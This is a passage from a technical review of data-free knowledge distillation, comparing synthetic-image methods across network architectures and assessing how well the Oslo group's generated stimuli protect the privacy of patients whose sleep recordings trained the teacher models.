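NAYER gives its generator information about the classes from a language model. CSWL varies the mix of coarse and fine patterns inside the generator so that it doesn't rely on only a few. It also stabilises training by having another network restore images after their strongest patterns are removed. CSWL's generator loss still includes the class term and uses the stored batch-normalisation statistics.

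On both CIFAR sets, a student trained without real photographs now does slightly better than the same network trained on them. This is possible because the real-data students in the table learned only from the true labels, without a teacher. Distillation on real photographs would be a fairer comparison, and in Chen and colleagues' experiments it added 0.4 points on CIFAR-10. Even so, data-free distillation has practically closed the gap on CIFAR for this pair of networks.

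The table overstates the progress on ImageNet. Its 68.00% for DeepInversion matches Yin and colleagues' short training run, but their longer run reached 73.8%, higher than any result in the table. Their teacher was somewhat better, but their student also kept a larger share of the teacher's accuracy, 95.5% compared with 91.9% for CSWL. Longer training with blended images may improve ImageNet accuracy more than the refinements to the generator since 2020.

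### When plain stimuli are enough

For handwritten digits and one-minute airflow signals, the class term with soft labels is enough if the student resembles its teacher. The Oslo students that were identical to their teachers came so close to the reference models trained on real data that adding more terms could improve them only a little. A hospital would gain more from testing the student designs it is likely to use.

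Simple images are also quite useful when the student starts as a copy of the teacher. Yin and colleagues extended an ImageNet classifier with 102 kinds of flower and used artificial images to keep it from forgetting its old classes. Its ImageNet accuracy was then 65.69% with DeepDream images, 68.03% with DeepInversion images and 68.73% with real photographs. When they added 200 kinds of bird instead, the accuracies were further apart, at 56.02%, 65.54% and 68.09% respectively. A new CIFAR-10 student, which did not start with the teacher's weights, reached only 30 to 40% with DeepDream images.

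Pruning works on the same principle and would suit weak devices. Yin and colleagues removed a fifth of the filters from a ResNet-50, which cut its accuracy from 76.1% to 16.6%. Retraining on images from Adaptive DeepInversion raised it to 73.3%, compared with 74.9% after retraining on 100,000 real photographs. However, the network's owner has to either do the pruning or give the weights away.

For a new student and colour photographs, the additions are worth having, and it makes sense to begin with those that need the least computation. Smooth starting images need no extra computation, and each relabelled copy needs one pass through the teacher. Matching the stored statistics requires a teacher that has them, as the CIFAR-10 teacher in the 2019 Oslo paper did. That network would be a good one for testing the statistics-matching term on Oslo stimuli, with and without the generator. The disagreement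 term makes sense mainly for an owner who trains the student in-house, since it ties the images to that student.

Computing time is a serious concern only for large images. Nikolaidis and colleagues needed 0.12 seconds per digit. DeepInversion at first took about 47 seconds of graphics-card time per ImageNet picture, or 2,800 hours for 215,000 pictures. Starting at half the resolution and enlarging the picture later reduced the time to about 4 seconds per picture, so a set of 140,000 takes roughly a week on one card.

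## Data-free distillation between unlike architectures

On photographs, matching the averages and variances stored in the teacher's batch-normalisation layers helped students more than any other addition, but many recent networks don't store these statistics. Yin and colleagues found that accuracy barely fell when they replaced a VGG student with a ResNet, but all their networks were convolutional and used batch normalisation. Distillation between a convolutional network and a transformer is harder. It can fail because the teacher contains too little information to guide the synthesis, or because a student with a different architecture can't learn from the synthetic images.

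### Teachers without stored statistics

Vision transformers and some newer convolutional networks, such as ConvNeXt, use layer normalisation, which rescales each example by its own average and variance. These networks therefore keep no running averages of their training data. When one of them is the teacher, DeepInversion can use only its class and smoothness terms.

In *Sparse Model Inversion*, Hu, Wei and colleagues (2024) made images this way from vision transformers and found that most of each image stayed close to noise. The patches that received the most attention in the transformer lowered the class loss from 10.78 to 0.12, whereas the background patches lowered it only to 10.69. They therefore discarded background patches during the optimisation, which made it up to 3.79 times as fast.

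In *Patch Rebirth*, Heo and Choi (2025) disputed that the discarded patches are useless. They kept about a quarter of the patches in each image, choosing them by high attention, by low attention, at random, or from the top of the picture. A student fine-tuned on 32 such images scored between 92.5% and 92.8% on CIFAR-10 in all four cases, against 95.4% for the teacher. Apparently, any patch can come to hold useful information if it is optimised for long enough. But 32 images could not teach a new network to classify photographs, so most of the student's ability must have come from its earlier training. A student that starts from random weights needs much better images.

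### Which statistics matter

He, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Statistical Priors*, investigated why the stored statistics help. They used CMI, an earlier method with a generator, and matched the statistics of only one block of the teacher at a time. A block is a group of layers, and their ResNet-34 has 16 blocks while their vision transformer has 12. Matching an early block barely improved the student over matching nothing. The benefit grew with depth, and matching only the deepest block worked nearly as well as matching all of them. The pattern was the same for ConvNeXt and for ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

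Since the transformer stores no statistics, He and colleagues computed them from the 50,000 real training images of CIFAR-10. This part of the test was not data-free, but it is the most useful part for the Oslo project. A hospital still has its recordings, so it could compute the same statistics for any teacher, even one that stores none, and use them to generate stimuli.

To explain the role of depth, He and colleagues divide the variance of the activations in the last layer before the output into three parts:

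$$\sum_d \sigma_d^2 = V_{\text{classes}} + V_{\text{images}} + V_{\text{places}}$$

The left side is the sum of the variances of all channels. $V_{\text{classes}}$ is the variance between the class averages, $V_{\text{images}}$ the variance among images of the same class, and $V_{\text{places}}$ the variance among places within an image. In a well-trained teacher, real images of a class cluster tightly around one point, so $V_{\text{classes}}$ makes up nearly the whole sum. $V_{\text{classes}}$ must also be large for artificial images, or the teacher could not classify them confidently. If their total variance has to match that of real images, $V_{\text{images}}$ and $V_{\text{places}}$ must be small, and the artificial images of each class must end up close to the point where the real ones cluster.

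Early layers give no such guarantee. He and colleagues prove this by constructing an example where two parts of an object appear in the same place in real images but in different places in artificial ones. Both kinds of image produce identical averages and variances in the first layer, and the teacher is confident about both. Yet a simple student trained on the artificial images does no better than chance on real ones, because it relies on a texture pattern that real images don't contain.

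The Oslo students lost only about one point when their stimuli were pushed away from real digits in a late layer, so digits may be too easy to need this kind of guidance.

### Three replacements for the statistics

He and colleagues' own method, UniDFKD, adds three components that don't depend on the teacher's architecture.

One component uses a language model, DeepSeek-V4, to write 200 short captions for each class from its name alone. A pretrained text encoder turns each caption into a vector, and a filter removes the unusual ones, leaving about half. The generator starts each image from one of the remaining vectors instead of pure noise, and receives that vector again in every block so that the caption's influence doesn't fade.

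Another component controls where in the image the evidence for a class appears. For class $c$ and place $(i,j)$, the evidence is

$$M_c[i,j] = \sum_d R_d[i,j]\, W_{dc}$$

where $R_d[i,j]$ is the activation of channel $d$ at that place, late in the teacher, and $W_{dc}$ is the weight that leads from the channel to the class. In photographs of objects, the evidence tends to lie near the centre. The generator's loss therefore compares the average map for a batch, $\bar{M}_c$, with a bell-shaped template $\pi$ that peaks near the centre:

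$$L_{\text{place}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c \big(1 - \cos(\bar{M}_c, \pi)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, and the cosine compares only the shapes of the two maps, not their size.

The last component applies when the student trains. The student has to match the teacher's evidence map for each image as well as the teacher's probabilities.

He and colleagues tested the components on CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer as teacher and a smaller one as student. Without any of them, the student reached 82.45%. Captions alone raised this to 89.77%, the template alone to 87.51% and matching maps alone to 88.29%. All three together gave 93.91%. Using a flat template lowered the score only slightly, to 93.20%, but one that pushed the evidence to the edges lowered it to 90.60%.

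UniDFKD needs none of the original data, but its captions and text encoder bring in outside knowledge. The method is still data-free, according to He and colleagues, because a text encoder can't produce pictures of a class. The default encoder was trained on text paired with images, but one trained on text alone gave practically the same scores. The method also worked well without any text, reaching 92.69% with only the template and the map matching.

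The outside knowledge would probably help less with sleep recordings, because captions could describe few relationships between the classes "apnoea" and "no apnoea", and an apnoea can occur anywhere in a minute of airflow. He et al. warn that a central template may not suit pathology or satellite images either.

### Results for eight pairs

He and colleagues experimented with ResNets, ConvNeXts, plain vision transformers (ViTs) and Swin, a transformer that computes attention within small windows. Each student was smaller than its teacher. Each cell in the table gives three percentages: the real-data reference, the best of four earlier methods, and UniDFKD.

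| Teacher → student | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet → ResNet | 95.20 / 95.21 / 95.33 | 77.10 / 77.54 / 77.37 | 84.72 / 78.60 / 83.08 |
| ConvNeXt → ConvNeXt | 97.41 / 79.28 / 94.47 | 82.50 / 70.09 / 80.23 | 86.27 / 39.50 / 83.40 |
| ViT → ViT | 94.01 / 85.86 / 93.91 | 73.80 / 57.51 / 70.41 | 83.20 / 39.30 / 71.16 |
| Swin → Swin | 96.08 / 78.18 / 91.75 | 79.22 / 68.41 / 77.94 | 88.30 / 29.76 / 71.00 |
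| ResNet → ViT | 94.01 / 93.38 / 94.54 | 73.80 / 70.92 / 74.59 | 83.20 / 66.54 / 70.32 |
| ConvNeXt → ViT | 94.01 / 43.72 / 91.99 | 73.80 / 34.46 / 73.15 | 83.20 / 11.74 / 68.36 |
| ViT → ResNet | 95.20 / 75.79 / 90.64 | 77.10 / 44.66 / 71.67 | 84.72 / 28.52 / 66.72 |
| Swin → ConvNeXt | 97.41 / 77.18 / 93.64 | 82.50 / 65.70 / 75.58 | 86.27 / 57.86 / 78.72 |

Only the ResNet teacher has batch normalisation. For the other three families, ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin, the best earlier method fell more than 43 points short of the reference on ImageNet-100 when teacher and student came from the same family. UniDFKD came within 3 points of the reference for ConvNeXt but was 12 points short for ViT and 17 for Swin.

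The comparison puts the earlier methods at a disadvantage, because they were designed to match stored statistics that these teachers don't have. He and colleagues tuned those methods' settings, but tuning can't replace the missing statistics. UniDFKD also matches the stored statistics when the teacher has them, so its 74.59% for a ResNet teacher and ViT student on CIFAR-100 reflects both the old guidance and the new. That is slightly above the reference of 73.80%, but as in the CSWL comparison, the reference student had no teacher, which makes it easier to beat.

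Full ImageNet remains difficult. He and colleagues tried it only with small artificial sets, using a ViT teacher and student. With a set 5% the size of the real training set, UniDFKD reached 36.32% accuracy, about twice the 18.27% of NAYER, the strongest earlier method overall.

### Weak images or an unsuitable student

The ResNet and ViT results cover all four combinations of teacher and student, unlike the Oslo experiments on digits. The table shows the gap for each pair in percentage points. A negative gap means the student did better than its real-data reference.

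| Teacher → student | NAYER, CIFAR-100 | UniDFKD, CIFAR-100 | NAYER, ImageNet-100 | UniDFKD, ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet → ResNet | −0.44 | −0.27 | 6.12 | 1.64 |
| ResNet → ViT | 2.88 | −0.79 | 16.66 | 12.88 |
| ViT → ResNet | 32.44 | 5.43 | 56.20 | 18.00 |
| ViT → ViT | 16.29 | 3.39 | 43.90 | 12.04 |

Comparing pairs that share a student shows the effect of the teacher. With NAYER on ImageNet-100, replacing the ResNet teacher with a ViT widened the gap by 39 points on average. The effect of a mismatch was 11 points, measured as the average gap of the two mixed pairs minus that of the two matched pairs, which is half the measure $I$ proposed for digits. So NAYER's failure came mostly from the ViT teacher, not the mismatch. With UniDFKD, the effect of the teacher shrank to 8 points, while the effect of the mismatch was still 9.

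Averaged over both teachers, NAYER's ResNet students lost 31 points on ImageNet-100 and its ViT students lost 30, so neither type of student is simply worse at learning from artificial images. This favours inductive bias as the explanation over the idea that convolutional students can cope with strange images from any source, though the question remains open for digits.

ConvNeXt helps separate two possible causes of the teacher effect in this table, the transformer design and the missing statistics, because it is convolutional but has no stored statistics. On CIFAR-100, NAYER's ViT student reached 70.92% with the ResNet teacher but only 34.46% with ConvNeXt, so the failure can occur without a transformer teacher. ConvNeXt differs from ResNet in other ways too, but He and colleagues' block-by-block test, which changed only the statistics, also suggests that the missing statistics are the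 cause.

The student's architecture also matters. When NAYER was used with a ConvNeXt teacher on CIFAR-100, a ConvNeXt student reached 66.48%, 16 points below its reference, while the ViT student was 39 points below its own. With the ResNet teacher, whose statistics guide the images, changing the student from ResNet to ViT widened the gap by only 3 points. A mismatch between teacher and student is therefore most harmful when the images are poor, which fits the Oslo results on digits.

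UniDFKD allows a cleaner comparison of students because its generator's loss doesn't depend on the student. On CIFAR-100, its ConvNeXt student was 2.3 points below the reference and its ViT student 0.7 points below, so better images had removed the disadvantage of being unlike the teacher. The disadvantage returned on ImageNet-100, where the ConvNeXt student was 3 points below the reference and the ViT student 15 points below.

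A student from a different architecture family than the teacher sometimes does better than one from the same family. With the Swin teacher on ImageNet-100, the ConvNeXt student did better than the Swin student, both with NAYER (57.86% against 29.76%) and with UniDFKD (78.72% against 71.00%).

### The same problem with real photographs

Some of the difficulty might arise even when the images are real photographs. Lin, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Perspective-Aware Teaching*, compared several distillation methods on real photographs from CIFAR-100, using 12 pairs of unlike networks. Ordinary distillation, which trains the student to match the teacher's outputs, improved on training with labels alone for 10 of the 12 pairs, and the average gain across all 12 was 3.2 points. Matching internal features was much less reliable. The table gives percentage accuracy for five of the pairs.

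| Teacher → student | Labels only | Matching outputs | Matching features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin → ResNet-18 | 74.01 | 78.74 | 78.87 |
| ViT → ResNet-18 | 74.01 | 77.26 | 77.71 |
| ConvNeXt → small ViT | 68.00 | 72.99 | 60.78 |
| ConvNeXt → ResMLP | 66.56 | 72.25 | 45.47 |
| ConvNeXt → small Swin | 72.63 | 76.44 | 24.06 |

In the last row, the student that matched features scored 52 points lower than the one that matched outputs, even though both trained on real photographs. In *Heterogeneous Complementary Distillation*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) attribute such failures to differences in how the networks represent space, locally in convolutional networks and globally in transformers.

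This can't be the whole explanation, because matching features worked well with a Swin teacher and a ResNet student. It also worked on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 teacher and a small ViT student, according to results collected in *HACD* (Wang and Zhou, 2026). That student reached 75.84%, compared with 75.10% for matching outputs and 72.17% for labels alone. The three worst failures on CIFAR-100 all involve ConvNeXt as the teacher, so the cause may be its features or how the method converts them.

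The failure can also be fixed. Lin and colleagues let the student blend its features from different places and depths before comparing them with the teacher's, and they adjusted the teacher's features to the student's progress. With these changes and output matching, the small Swin reached 80.74%.

Even the outputs of teachers differ between architecture families. For each photograph in CIFAR-100, Wang and Zhou took the five wrong classes that a teacher ranked highest and measured what share belonged to the same broader category as the right class. The share was 30% for a convolutional teacher but only 14 to 16% for transformer and perceptron teachers, compared with about 4% by chance. A transformer's soft labels may therefore give a student less information about which classes are alike.

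Wang and Zhou's method trains the student to reproduce how the teacher's outputs for different images relate, without copying the exact probabilities. It raised the small Swin's accuracy to 82.46%. Part of such gains comes from the training settings. For the ConvNeXt teacher and small ViT, ordinary output matching reached about 81.2% under Wang and Zhou's settings, far above the 72.99% in Lin and colleagues' table. Wang and Zhou's method added only 1.3 points to the 81.2%.

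He and colleagues also tested the ConvNeXt teacher with the small ViT. On real photographs, even the lower result for output matching was 5 points above training with labels alone. On NAYER's artificial images, the student was 39 points below its reference. For a ViT teacher and a ResNet-18 student, the figures were 3 points above and 32 below. The studies' teachers and training settings differ, but hardly enough to explain gaps this large. A student with a different architecture can learn from the teacher's outputs if the images are good, so most of the loss in data-free distillation comes from the images.

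Using real images doesn't solve the separate problem of matching features between the two networks. UniDFKD partly avoids this problem by comparing maps of the evidence for each class, which, unlike a raw activation, means the same thing in both networks.

### Images for several teachers at once

It is possible to do without both class labels and stored statistics. Yavuz, Sarıyıldız and Larlus (2026), in *IDeaL*, start from Dead Leaves, pictures that a simple program builds from overlapping random shapes. They then change the pixels so that four frozen teachers respond to the different patches of a picture in different ways. For teacher $i$, the loss is

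$$\mathcal{L}_i = \frac{1}{P^2}\sum_{\ell} \big\lVert \Gamma_i^{\ell} - \mathbf{I} \big\rVert_F^2$$

Here $P$ is the number of patches, and $\Gamma_i^{\ell}$ is the matrix of cosine similarities between their representations in layer $\ell$. The identity matrix $\mathbf{I}$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the loss is lowest when no two patches have similar representations. A similar term discourages similarity between whole images, and another encourages smooth images.

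The student learns to match the features of all four teachers. The table gives its accuracy on ImageNet for different numbers of images.

| Images | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 72.6% | 77.0% | 81.7% | 83.2% |
| Random noise | 21.1% | 21.6% | 22.7% | 22.6% |
| Dead Leaves | 64.7% | 66.6% | 67.1% | 66.9% |
| IDeaL | 74.1% | 77.0% | 78.0% | 78.2% |

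With up to 10,000 images, the optimised pictures were at least as useful as photographs, but larger sets added little. The scores in the table are not comparable with UniDFKD's because, after distillation, Yavuz and colleagues froze the student and trained a linear classifier on its features using real, labelled photographs. The scores therefore measure the quality of the student's features, not its performance without real data.

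Optimising each picture for all four teachers worked better than mixing pictures made for one teacher each (77.0% against 75.1%, with 10,000 pictures each). This somewhat supports the idea that the Oslo project could make each stimulus from several teachers. But all four teachers and the student were vision transformers of the same size. With a smaller transformer as the student, the gap between training on a million IDeaL pictures and on a million photographs grew from 5 to 8 points. A convolutional student would be a harder test, which Yavuz and colleagues could run with their existing pictures because these depend only on the teachers.

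## Whether the stimuli hide whose data trained the teacher

The methods described so far all try to transfer as much as possible from the teacher to the student. A hospital also has to withhold anything that reveals whose recordings the teacher learned from. No stimulus is a recording of a patient, but the stimuli depend on the teacher's weights, which depend on the patients' data. Participants in the A3 study have paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, so anyone who found out that a neighbour took part would also learn of the diagnosis.

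### Suppressing the patient's identity

In their longer study, Nikolaidis and colleagues extended the generation loop with a second network, $h_U$, which learns from the real data to tell which patient an example came from. During generation, the program alternates two kinds of step. One raises the teacher's probability for the chosen class, as before. The other moves the identity network's output towards the patients' overall frequencies in the data, which is the best guess for someone who hasn't seen the signal. The loss for this step is

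$$L_U(\theta_G) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{u} \hat{p}(u)\,\log h_U^{(u)}\big(G(\theta_G, z_i)\big)$$

where $\hat{p}(u)$ is patient $u$'s share of the data. The program keeps a stimulus only if it passes the acceptance threshold and its $L_U$ is below a second threshold.

The group explains this with a classifier that detects smiles in 150 photographs: 100 of John, 20 of Mary and 30 of Tom, so the target frequencies are 0.67, 0.13 and 0.20. The table gives the loss for four possible outputs of the identity network.

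| Output | John | Mary | Tom | $L_U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the frequencies | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| Points to John | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.07 |
| Equal for everyone | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| Points to Tom | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 2.42 |

Pointing to John costs little, because John is the best guess anyway. The loss can't fall below 0.86 for any output. Like the distillation loss, it is the sum of a divergence, which is at least 0, and an entropy that the generator can't change:

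$$-\sum_u \hat{p}(u)\log\hat{p}(u) = 0.270 + 0.269 + 0.322 \approx 0.86$$

The published thresholds seem to be below this minimum. They are 0.5 for an experiment with four people and 0.4 for one with ten. If the people contributed about equally, the minimum is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ in the first case and $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ in the second, so no stimulus could pass. Each run reportedly draws its threshold between the listed value and 1, but even 1 is too low. The most likely explanation is that the code averages over patients where the formula has a sum. The minimums are then 0.35 and 0.23, and both thresholds are reachable. They would also be reachable if they applied to the divergence alone.

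If the code does average, the thresholds are lenient. With ten people and a threshold of 0.4, a stimulus could pass even if the identity network gave one of them a probability of 89%. With four people and a threshold of 0.5, that probability could be as high as 77%. The optimiser may usually have gone much further than the threshold required, but the study doesn't report the final losses.

### What the theory covers

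Nikolaidis and colleagues support the method with a small calculation. An attacker looks at one image and decides whether it shows Tom. A correct "yes" scores $1/p(\text{Tom})$ and a correct "no" scores $1/(1-p(\text{Tom}))$, so that rare people count as much as common ones. The expected scores for an image $x$ are

$$\text{yes: } \frac{p(\text{Tom}\mid x)}{p(\text{Tom})} \qquad \text{no: } \frac{1-p(\text{Tom}\mid x)}{1-p(\text{Tom})}$$

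Tom's share is 0.2. If an image has a 0.6 probability of being Tom, "yes" scores 3 on average and "no" scores 0.5. If the probability is 0.2, both answers score 1 and the attacker gains nothing by looking at the image. Suppression is meant to find stimuli for which every patient's probability equals that patient's share.

The group says this is not guaranteed, because such stimuli may not exist, the networks only approximate the true probabilities, and the optimisation may fail. The calculation also covers only an attacker with a single stimulus, whereas a hospital would release thousands. A slight lean towards one patient in each stimulus could add up to strong evidence.

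If a patient has few recordings, the identity network may learn their traits poorly, and the generator can't suppress a trait that the network doesn't detect. The group replies that such patients also have a lower target probability, which makes the target easier to reach. But a low output from a network that can't recognise a patient doesn't stop a better network from recognising them. The group didn't test this because it mostly used balanced data.

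### Linking stimuli to sleepers

In these experiments, a hypothetical attacker has stolen sleep recordings labelled with people's names and wants to know which of those people also contributed to an anonymous public dataset. The attacker trains a classifier to recognise the people in the stolen data, then applies it to the public data.

For Apnea-ECG, Nikolaidis and colleagues used four breathing-related signals from eight people and cut each recording into three parts. They gave one part to the attacker, put the second in the public dataset and used the third to test apnoea detection. The public dataset and the test set included only four of the eight people. The researchers compared three versions of the public dataset and repeated the experiment ten times.

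| Public dataset | Identification kappa | Apnoea-detection kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 0.766 | 0.980 |
| Plain stimuli | 0.251 | 0.903 |
| Stimuli with suppression | 0.004 | 0.968 |

Suppression seems to remove the link to the sleepers almost completely, with little loss of accuracy. It even gave better apnoea detection than plain stimuli. The group doesn't explain the improvement, but the additional steps may push the generator in more varied directions, as the preliminary movement of 2019 was meant to do.

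The parts come from the same night, so the attacker's classifier may recognise a sensor's position as well as the person. This makes the attack on real recordings easier than with recordings from different nights.

A more serious problem is that apnoea partly reveals identity in this dataset. The people left in the public part are a01, a04, c01 and c03. In Apnea-ECG, the letter a marks people with at least 100 minutes of apnoea and c marks people with fewer than five. A real minute with an apnoea would almost certainly come from a01 or a04, yet suppression pushes the identity network to give all four people about the same probability. When suppression succeeds on an apnoea stimulus, the network's output may be wrong while the identifying information is still there. Nikolaidis and colleagues recognise this kind of conflict in principle, giving the example of a classifier for long hair when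 Tom is the only person in the data who has it.

### Sleep stages and differential privacy

The second experiment used brain waves from 21 people in the open Sleep-EDF collection. The task was to assign each 30-second period to one of five stages, from awake to deep sleep. Two people were used only for testing. The attacker had half a night from each of the other 19, and the public dataset came from the other halves of ten of those nights. Nikolaidis and colleagues tried a dense attacker and a convolutional one. They also tested GANs and variational autoencoders, with and without differential privacy, and CFUR, a method that alters real data so that a competing network can't identify the person. All values are kappas.

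| Public dataset | Sleep stages | Dense attacker | Convolutional attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0.827 | 0.414 | 0.440 |
| Plain stimuli | 0.704 | 0.091 | 0.016 |
| Stimuli with suppression | 0.769 | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| GAN | 0.609 | 0.270 | 0.100 |
| GAN, $\epsilon = 10$ | 0.108 | 0.048 | −0.020 |
| Autoencoder | 0.387 | 0.263 | 0.226 |
| Autoencoder, $\epsilon = 10$ | 0.360 | 0.165 | 0.036 |
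| CFUR, mild distortion | 0.652 | 0.296 | 0.129 |
| CFUR, medium distortion | 0.427 | 0.231 | 0.109 |
| CFUR, strong distortion | 0.196 | 0.022 | 0.001 |

Stimuli with suppression gave the best sleep staging results of all the artificial datasets. CFUR with strong distortion and the GAN with differential privacy had similarly low identification scores but were nearly useless for sleep staging.

The comparison with differential privacy is less informative than it looks. A training procedure $M$ is differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible results,

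$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

With $\epsilon = 3$, one record can make a result about 20 times as likely, apart from the tiny $\delta$. With $\epsilon = 10$, the factor is about 22,000. A record is a single 30-second period, and each sleeper contributes hundreds. For $k$ records the exponent grows to $k\epsilon$, so a whole night has no meaningful protection. This may be why a stricter setting didn't help the autoencoder. The dense attacker scored 0.161 at $\epsilon = 100$ and 0.184 at $\epsilon = 3$.

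The group knew of this limitation and argued that protecting whole recordings would reduce performance even more. That is surely right with ten people, because differential privacy works by hiding one contributor among many. It has a better chance with A3's 438 patients, but the group ran no identification test on A3.

### Nobody knows whose stimulus it is

For real recordings, the identification score measures how often the attacker names the right person. Stimuli have no right person, so Nikolaidis and colleagues treated their own identity network's output as the correct answer. The scores for stimuli therefore measure agreement between two networks, and the fall from 0.766 to 0.251 is between two different quantities.

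Suppression makes a low score almost inevitable. The generator makes the identity network uncertain, so the network's top answer is close to arbitrary, and an attacker who gives a different answer hasn't failed. For the sleep stages, the group retrained the identity network before using it for labelling. This weakens the objection somewhat, but the new network learned the same task from the same patients.

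In the sleep-stage experiment, the convolutional attacker scores 0.016 on plain stimuli and the dense one scores 0.091, although the convolutional one is slightly better on real data. As with the GAN's recordings, the attacker that resembles the dense identity network agrees with it more often.

Low agreement doesn't prove that the stimuli lack information either. On digits, a dense network trained on real data recognised few of the stimuli, yet a dense student learned a good deal from them. Similarly, a network trained on real recordings might miss information about identity that a network trained on stimuli could learn. The group's attackers trained only on real recordings. An attacker with stolen recordings could instead train teachers on them, generate stimuli from each teacher, and learn how the stimuli change when a given person is in the data.

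The 2019 experiment with two teams of Apnea-ECG patients included a better-designed test. Nikolaidis and colleagues made each team's stimuli from a separate teacher, so they knew which team every stimulus came from. A network trained to tell the teams apart identified the correct team for 91.07% of the first team's minutes of real data and 89.98% of the second's. It did so for 56.36% of the first team's stimuli and 58.74% of the second's.

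The paper concluded that the network couldn't distinguish the teams' stimuli, which is slightly too strong. A network with no information about the teams could do well on one team's stimuli only by doing badly on the other's, so its two percentages would add up to about 100. Here they add up to 115. The paper doesn't say how many stimuli it tested, so chance may explain some of the excess. These stimuli had no suppression, and the test would be worth repeating with it.

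### Guessing whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference is an attack that tries to determine whether a record was in a model's training data. It often works because models tend to give more confident predictions on examples they were trained on. Nikolaidis and colleagues took 15,000 minutes of data from A3 and trained a teacher on half of them, then trained a student on the teacher's stimuli. The attacker was a small network whose only input was a classifier's output. They trained it on two thirds of the minutes, labelled by membership, and tested it on the rest. For Apnea-ECG, they used 1,000 minutes instead of 15,000.

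| Kappa of the attack | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 0.231 | 0.042 |
| Apnea-ECG | 0.120 | 0.044 |

Since half of the minutes were members, a kappa of 0.231 means that 61.6% of the guesses were right, and 0.042 means 52.1%. The student leaks much less than the teacher under this attack. But the attack is weak even against the teacher, and its average success doesn't show how the risk is distributed. A kappa of 0.042 could mean that the attacker had a tiny advantage on every minute, or that they knew the answer with certainty for 4.2% of the minutes and guessed the others.

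Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, make this objection more generally. They imagine a defence that publishes whether one particular person is in the data and protects everyone else. Its average leakage shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, though that person has no privacy. They propose attacking the most vulnerable records, adapting the attack to the defence, and comparing the defence with a well-tuned differentially private model. When they did this for five defences without formal guarantees, they found about ten times the leakage that standard tests had shown, and none of the five was competitive with the differentially private model.

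The Oslo test meets none of these standards. It averages over all minutes, uses a simple attack and has no differentially private classifier for comparison. It attacks only the student, but the hospital would release the stimuli and their soft labels, which an attacker could use to train any number of students. It also tests whether individual minutes can be identified as training data, while a patient cares whether anyone can tell that they were in the study. The group writes that membership inference isn't designed for methods like theirs, and that new attacks might defeat the approach.

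### Later tests of similar methods

A 2022 dispute shows how easily an averaged test can mislead. Dong, Zhao and Lyu (2022), in *Privacy for Free*, argued that dataset condensation, which compresses a training set into a few artificial examples, protects privacy as a side effect. Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022), in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, found a flaw in how Dong and colleagues had compared condensation with a trivial alternative, training on a random 1% of the data. Dong and colleagues had reported an attack advantage of 92.8% against this alternative, but they had measured it on a smaller and more exposed group of records. Measured in the same way as for condensation, the advantage was 1.6%, statistically no different from condensation's 1.06%. Carlini and colleagues also built two datasets that differed in one image and could tell every time which one condensation had used.

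Distillation has a similar weakness. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, trained students on real examples that the teacher had labelled but never trained on. Their attack builds on LiRA, a method that trains many models with and without the record in question and fits a bell curve to the scores of each group. For a new model with score $s$, it computes

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s \mid \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(s \mid \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

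and a high ratio points to membership. On average distillation reduced the leakage, but many of the teacher's examples were nearly as exposed in the student as in the teacher. In one case the attack was right 73% of the time about a photograph of a red parrot, using only predictions for ten other images. Just two of these showed birds, and most of the others had similar red hues.

The soft labels on the stimuli help the student a lot, but they can also carry traces of single training records. The student can't contain more information about the patients than the stimuli and labels it learned from, but Jagielski and colleagues had more success attacking students than attacking the labels directly, so a hospital should test both the student and the labels. Releasing hard labels instead might reduce the leakage, but it would make the student considerably less accurate.

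Zhao and Zhang (2025) provide the closest evidence in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, which tests data-free distillation on CIFAR-10. They added mislabelled photographs to the training data to stand in for the most vulnerable records, then counted how many an attacker could identify while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of photographs that weren't in the training data.

| Model | Accuracy | Planted photographs found |
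|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 100% |
| Data-free distillation | 92.09% | 43.38% |
| Differentially private training, tuned for accuracy | 90.36% | 9.31% |
| Differentially private training, more noise | 83.26% | 0.40% |

The student never saw a private photograph, and the artificial images could look entirely different from the planted ones. The teacher's outputs for one such pair still had a correlation of nearly 0.999, which let the student learn what the teacher had memorised about the planted photograph. In the longer Oslo study, Nikolaidis and colleagues searched for the stimulus closest to any real example and found no visual resemblance. That check rules out copied recordings but not this kind of leak.

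The result doesn't apply directly to the Oslo students. In data-free distillation the generator keeps producing new images as the student trains, while an Oslo student learns from a fixed set, which may give it fewer chances to pick up such traces. A mislabelled photograph is also an extreme case. But specialists label the apnoeas in A3 by hand, so some of those labels are probably wrong too, and some patients surely breathe unlike anyone else.

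Research on language models suggests the same, though it uses real or model-written text. *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that none of the distillation methods it tested protected the teacher's private data. Attacks on students scored about 70% as high as attacks on the teacher, but this ratio is hard to interpret because the score is the area under the curve, where guessing already gives 0.5. Cui, Zhang and Pei (2025), in *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation*, found similar overall attack accuracy for teachers and students, but students protected the actual training records less well. *Leaky Students* (2026) found that attacks on distilled models still worked when the attacker prepared the attacks with a different dataset from the same field. Someone attacking A3 might likewise prepare with public sleep recordings.

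### A test on whole patients

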